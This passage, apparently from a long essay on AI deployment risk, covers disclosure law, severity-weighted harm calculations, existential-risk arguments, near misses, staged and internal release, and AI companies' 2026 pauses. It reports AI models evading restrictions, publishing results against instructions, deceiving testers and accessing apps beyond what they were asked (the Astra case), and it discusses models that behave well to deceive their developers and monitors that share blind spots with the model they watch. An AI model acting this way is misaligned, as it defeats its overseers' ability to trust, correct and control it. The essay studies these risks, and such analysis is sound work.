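Hospitals offer some evidence that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. The rate of new lawsuits later fell by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The policy also combined disclosure with compensation, which AI companies rarely offer.

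Aviation rules protect candor without hiding the facts of a crash. People who report near misses are protected from penalties, and American law keeps the safety board's conclusions out of damages suits. Injured passengers can still sue the airline, and their lawyers can use the investigators' factual findings. An AI law could similarly protect near-miss reports and companies' analyses of what went wrong, while giving injured people the records of what the system did. California and New York instead keep the reported facts from the public, and their laws do not clearly prevent a plaintiff's lawyers from obtaining the company's own analysis.

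## How severity changes the argument

Even if every incident taught every company a lesson, people would accept learning from some failures and not from others. When a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a shop, someone wastes an afternoon, and hardly anyone would delay the product by a year to prevent that. If the chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, most people would want the company to have tested it for longer. The usual defense of learning from deployment, which compares the harm before a fix with the harm avoided afterwards, can't explain why people judge these two cases differently.

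### When severity matters

Say that an early release leads to S failures before the company finds and fixes a fault. The fix then prevents A failures that would have happened later if nobody had found the fault. If each failure costs h, the release costs Sh and saves Ah, so the net gain over never learning is

*(A − S) × h.*

If 50 failures happen before the fix and the fix prevents 1,000 more, the net gain is 950h, where h is the harm per failure. That is $95,000 if each failure costs $100, and 950 lives if each failure kills one person. The gain grows with h and stays positive however severe the failures are. Anyone who compares learning only with never learning will therefore approve the release whether the first 50 failures cost $100 each or kill 50 people.

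But the company usually has another choice, which is to test for longer. If extra tests would cost C, including what users lose by waiting, and would catch a share q of the S failures, testing first is better when

*q × S × h > C.*

If tests cost $10 million and prevent 25 of the 50 failures, they are worth running when each failure would cost more than $400,000.

| Each failure is | Cost of one failure (h) | Harm the tests prevent | Worth $10 million? |
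|---|---|---|---|
| A bad answer | $100 | $2,500 | No |
| A large financial loss | $20,000 | $500,000 | No |
| A serious injury | $1 million | $25 million | Yes |
| A death | $13 million | $325 million | Yes |

The figure for a death is roughly what the US Department of Transportation uses, and the others are only examples. At $13 million per death, the tests would pay for themselves even if they caught only one failure in 60. A company can therefore be justified in releasing a chatbot and correcting its factual errors later, but not in treating its answers about overdoses the same way.

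A defender of early release can reply that tests catch few severe failures because these are often the strangest ones. If that is true, it is a good reply. If the tests caught only 1 percent of the 50 failures, they would be worth running only if each failure cost more than $20 million, which is above the official value of a life. But the company has to show that tests would miss the severe failures in particular, not just that they miss many failures in general.

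The company also has to estimate h, and early failures can mislead it. A fault might cost $100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the remaining one. Its average cost is about $1 million, high enough to justify the tests. But the first 50 failures have a 95 percent chance of all costing $100, and a company that relied on its own records would probably conclude that the fault was trivial.

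### When the sum breaks down

These formulas assume that failures happen one after another and that the company can step in between early and later ones. These assumptions can fail in several ways when harm is severe.

The company may not notice the harm. If a fault causes harm at a steady rate, the harm before the fix (S) depends on how long the company takes to find and repair the fault, and the harm avoided (A) depends on how long the model stays in use afterwards. A exceeds S only if the company fixes the fault in the first half of the model's life. For a model that the company replaces after six months, that means within about 90 days, and Anthropic took 72 days just to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If nobody ever notices the fault, A is zero. Testing later models for the same fault increases A a great deal, because the fix then protects people for much longer than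 one model's life.

Harm can also happen faster than any repair. Once OpenAI decided to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, the rollback took about a day. That is quick for a fault that affects people over weeks of conversation, but too slow to help with one that does all its damage in an hour.

Many copies of a model can fail together. A company can learn from the first few failures if a fault affects copies at random, but not if every copy reacts badly to the same trigger, such as a particular date or a widely read web page, because the failures then happen at once. This happened on a small scale when two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed truck within minutes of each other.

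Some harm is irreversible. A rollback protects later users but can't undo the harm that prompted it, and an early user who dies won't benefit from the safer system. Sometimes the release is irreversible too. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't make them install a patch, so the fix prevents fewer failures than it would in an online service.

Finally, a failure can be so large that few people are left to benefit from the lesson. If it kills a share f of everyone it could reach, a fix can save at most the remaining 1 − f. When f is above one half, A can't exceed S among the people alive at the time. Future generations could add to A, but only if some people survive.

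### The largest single loss

A total also leaves out who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of what people must accept if they judge risks only by the expected number of deaths:

- They must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that 50 people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because 0.0005 expected deaths is fewer than 0.001.
- They must prefer exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death to exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than one.

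Many people would choose differently in both cases, in the first because they want extra caution about disasters, and in the second because they don't want one person to bear nearly all of the risk.

The same thing happens with product releases. Suppose that testing a chatbot for longer would inconvenience each of its 20 million users by the equivalent of $1, and would prevent one person from suffering a loss. Immediate release produces the smaller total loss whenever that person's loss is below $20 million. This is true whether the person would lose $100 or their life, valued at $13 million. But the strongest complaint against release grows from $100 to a life, while the strongest complaint against waiting is still $1.

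On the ex post view, which gives full weight to an injury that somebody is almost certain to suffer, the company should test for longer to prevent the death. On the ex ante view, which looks at people's prospects beforehand, each user faces a 1 in 20 million risk of death, valued at 65 cents, and saves $1 by getting the product now. Users therefore have no complaint, but a bystander who faces the same risk does, because they don't save the dollar.

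Severity strengthens the early users' complaint less when the alternative is never learning from the failure. If the fault, left uncorrected, would kill 1,000 later users, each of them has as much to lose as each of the 50 early users, and there are more of them. Severity is therefore a much stronger objection to skipping a useful test than to learning from a failure that no test could have caught.

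In the encyclopedia's version of the argument that everyone takes a turn, society may expose a person to a risk if its overall way of sharing risks is fair and leaves that person better off. This argument fits severe risks from AI agents poorly. The owner of a small website exposes an AI company to no comparable risk, and the benefits of living in a society with AI would have to be very large to make up for a real chance of ruin.

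### When nobody can try again

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways to cope with it. A "terminal" one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects. An existential risk is terminal for humanity. It would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

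Learning from deployment depends on other people surviving a fatal fault so that they can investigate and fix it. An existential disaster would leave no one in that position. Bostrom concludes that trial and error is "unworkable" for these risks. People would have to foresee them, act beforehand and accept the burdens of doing so, including moral ones. He also warns that our instincts and institutions developed through disasters that humanity survived many times, such as earthquakes and epidemics, so they may be poorly suited to a disaster that can happen only once.

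This conclusion is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show that AI poses such a risk. Bostrom did list a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, among the ways humanity might end. But Wildavsky, who defended trial and error, could accept Bostrom's point and still argue that AI's failures will be small enough to learn from. The disagreement is about whether people will learn what they need to know from smaller failures before one occurs that they can't survive.

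Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, thinks they mostly won't. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks people could work out alignment if they had unlimited retries, or if they could go back four years after every disaster and start again. He accepts that weaker systems provide plenty of information, but doubts whether it will apply to stronger ones. Some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous, and others may come back after an early patch has suppressed them. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. A weak system may be unable to do this, so developers can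 learn little from its good record about a system that can.

Developers could try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would work only if they correctly predicted which problems to look for, produced them in a realistic form, and found solutions that still worked in much more capable systems.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks Yudkowsky often slides from that claim to a different one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. In his view, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception before it becomes dangerous. He also expects capabilities to grow gradually, so that before any system can do something overwhelming, others will have done slightly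 less impressive things, and developers will have kept training their systems throughout.

Christiano nevertheless concedes that the usual pressure to solve technical problems may be missing for alignment. People usually solve such problems because failures force them to. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it until too late. He thinks this hardly affects the scientific problem but makes the institutional one far harder. Deployment will provide useful feedback, and companies will be able to sell their products without acting on it.

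OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Its long-running model got around restrictions where earlier models had given up, so their records were a poor guide to its behavior, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the failures were small, and OpenAI used them to build tests and monitors, as Christiano would expect. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Nobody knows yet whether the same method would work on a model that could hide its failures.

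A record without disasters can't settle the dispute either. If each new generation of models had a 10 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, five generations in a row would still pass safely 59 percent of the time. People could easily conclude from those five successes that the method was working.

### Ways to learn with less harm

#### Near misses

If a safeguard stops 99 failures out of 100, the chance that none of the first ten failures will hurt anybody is 90 percent. A company that investigates those ten near misses can usually fix the fault before anyone is hurt, while one that waits for an injury will on average ignore about 99 near misses first.

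That calculation depends on the safeguard still working when it is needed. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described stacking several defenses so that all of them would have to fail for an incident to occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness of such plans with a factory that has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy all three, so the chance of them failing together is higher than the one in a billion it would be if they failed independently. Likewise, an AI monitor might share blind spots with the model it watches, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways.

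Companies can also misjudge how serious a near miss was. OpenAI rated some unwanted actions by its long-running model as low in severity, and at least one of them had no effect only because it timed out. That rating may be correct, but it should depend on what the action could have done rather than on the fact that it happened to fail.

#### Staged release

Staged release limits common failures very well. If a fault affects one user in 100, a trial with 1,000 users will almost certainly reveal it while causing about ten failures. Releasing to 100 million users at once would cause about a million.

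Trials work much less well for finding rare failures. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in 100,000. If the company releases the product to 100 million people, the fault will affect about 1,000 of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault in a trial, the company would need 300,000 users and should expect three of them to be harmed.

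A trial with a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case of a fault will produce about three on average, however rare the fault is, though a rarer fault requires a larger trial. Losing three afternoons to find a fault is a minor harm, but three deaths are a serious one. If a single case would be a catastrophe, no trial of this kind is acceptable at any size. Staged release can help with such faults only if they produce some milder sign first and the company is looking for it.

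#### Internal deployment

A company can pause and repair an internally deployed model without taking a product away from anyone, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. OpenAI made its first new safeguards deliberately conservative, and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It also warns that as models take on longer tasks, the failures that tests miss "may carry greater consequences".

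The people most obviously at risk are employees, who are in a better position than most early users. They know that the model is experimental, they are paid for their work, and they can report a problem to someone with the power to switch the model off. There are also far fewer of them than ChatGPT users. Internal deployment therefore makes S much smaller for faults that harm the person using the model.

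The number of employees hardly matters for a fault that harms outsiders, because one copy of the model with internet access may be enough to cause the harm. TechSpot reported that the attack on Hugging Face was one of two events that led OpenAI to slow its development. Organizations in Hugging Face's position have even less to gain than the usual bystander, because the public might never get the model.

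Withdrawing a model doesn't recall what it has already sent out. OpenAI quickly took down a result that its long-running model had posted publicly against instructions, but other people had already used the result in their own work. The result was a useful way to train a small language model, so its spread did no harm. If the model had published someone's medical records instead, the same short delay before removal would have mattered a great deal.

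Outsiders also find out less about failures in internal deployment, because they can't save the conversation or try to reproduce the failure as users and journalists can with a public chatbot. Yet a very severe failure would affect people everywhere, including those who had never heard of the model.

Companies have started to introduce safeguards earlier for this reason. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached that threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that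 November, describes safeguards for each stage: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and added protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for public release.

### Making progress wait for safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some risks might become unacceptable and mentioned, as one option, releasing what an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. For example, it could release a medicine designed by a model without releasing the model. This would prevent misuse by customers, but everyone would still depend on the company to control the model internally.

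Sam Altman went further on September 23, 2026, telling the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and calling for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this would rule out almost any work on powerful AI, because nobody can show that the risk is exactly zero. A workable rule has to specify how small the risk must be, or what a company has to show before it goes ahead.

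#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Five days after Altman's speech, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without asking for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Working without human help made the model worth selling, but it also made these faults more dangerous, because people can't stop an agent they aren't supervising.

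This was close to the opposite of what OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it released an update despite its testers' unease. In 2026 OpenAI found the problem without exposing its customers to it, and gave up a product it could have sold. The case also weakens the claim that companies can discover such faults only through public release. It doesn't show that OpenAI would catch every fault of this kind, since a model that deceived its testers more skillfully might have passed. The decision also doesn't remove the risk of using such models internally. Jain seemed to recognize this, saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

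#### The November proposals

On November 30, 2026, the heads of the two best-known AI companies each proposed slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development, mainly because AI systems might soon build more powerful versions of themselves without humans. He said Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

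Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that any company wanting to pass the next capability threshold first show it has sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control.

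Under both proposals, a company would need its safeguards ready before it took the next step, which reverses the usual order of learning from deployment.

A wait helps only if it is long enough for problems to appear. If problems took 72 days on average to come to light, and each undiscovered problem had the same chance of appearing every day, a 14-day wait would reveal about 18 percent of them. A team that spent those 14 days looking for problems should find many more, so what Anthropic does during the wait matters more than how long it waits.

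It is also hard to show that safeguards are sufficient without testing them on the system that might defeat them. OpenAI wants developers to work toward "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a system is safe enough. But it calls them an aspiration and accepts that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Much of the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, so the value of a safety case depends on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about how much developers can learn from those systems.

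Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent can refuse to raise a limit. Perplexity is also a poor guide to severity, because a model controlling a power plant could do much more damage than one that predicts text better but runs in a sealed test environment.

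Waiting also does harm, and may cause deaths. If a six-week delay postponed a treatment that would save 1,000 people a year, about 115 more people would die. But if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by even 1 in 50 million, it would save about 160 lives on average among the eight billion people alive now. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely, so at this level of severity the comparison depends almost entirely on a guess.

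The two companies have a strong reason to want other developers to wait too. If five developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a global disaster, the combined risk would be about 4.9 percent. If one of them stopped, it would lose all its business but lower the risk only to 3.9 percent. Bostrom argued in 2002 that everyone benefits from a lower existential risk, so markets may provide too little protection against it. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

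Until developers agree on such standards, competition can weaken the safeguards a company already has. OpenAI said in its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Such an adjustment could leave bystanders with less protection from OpenAI's models because a different company had been careless.
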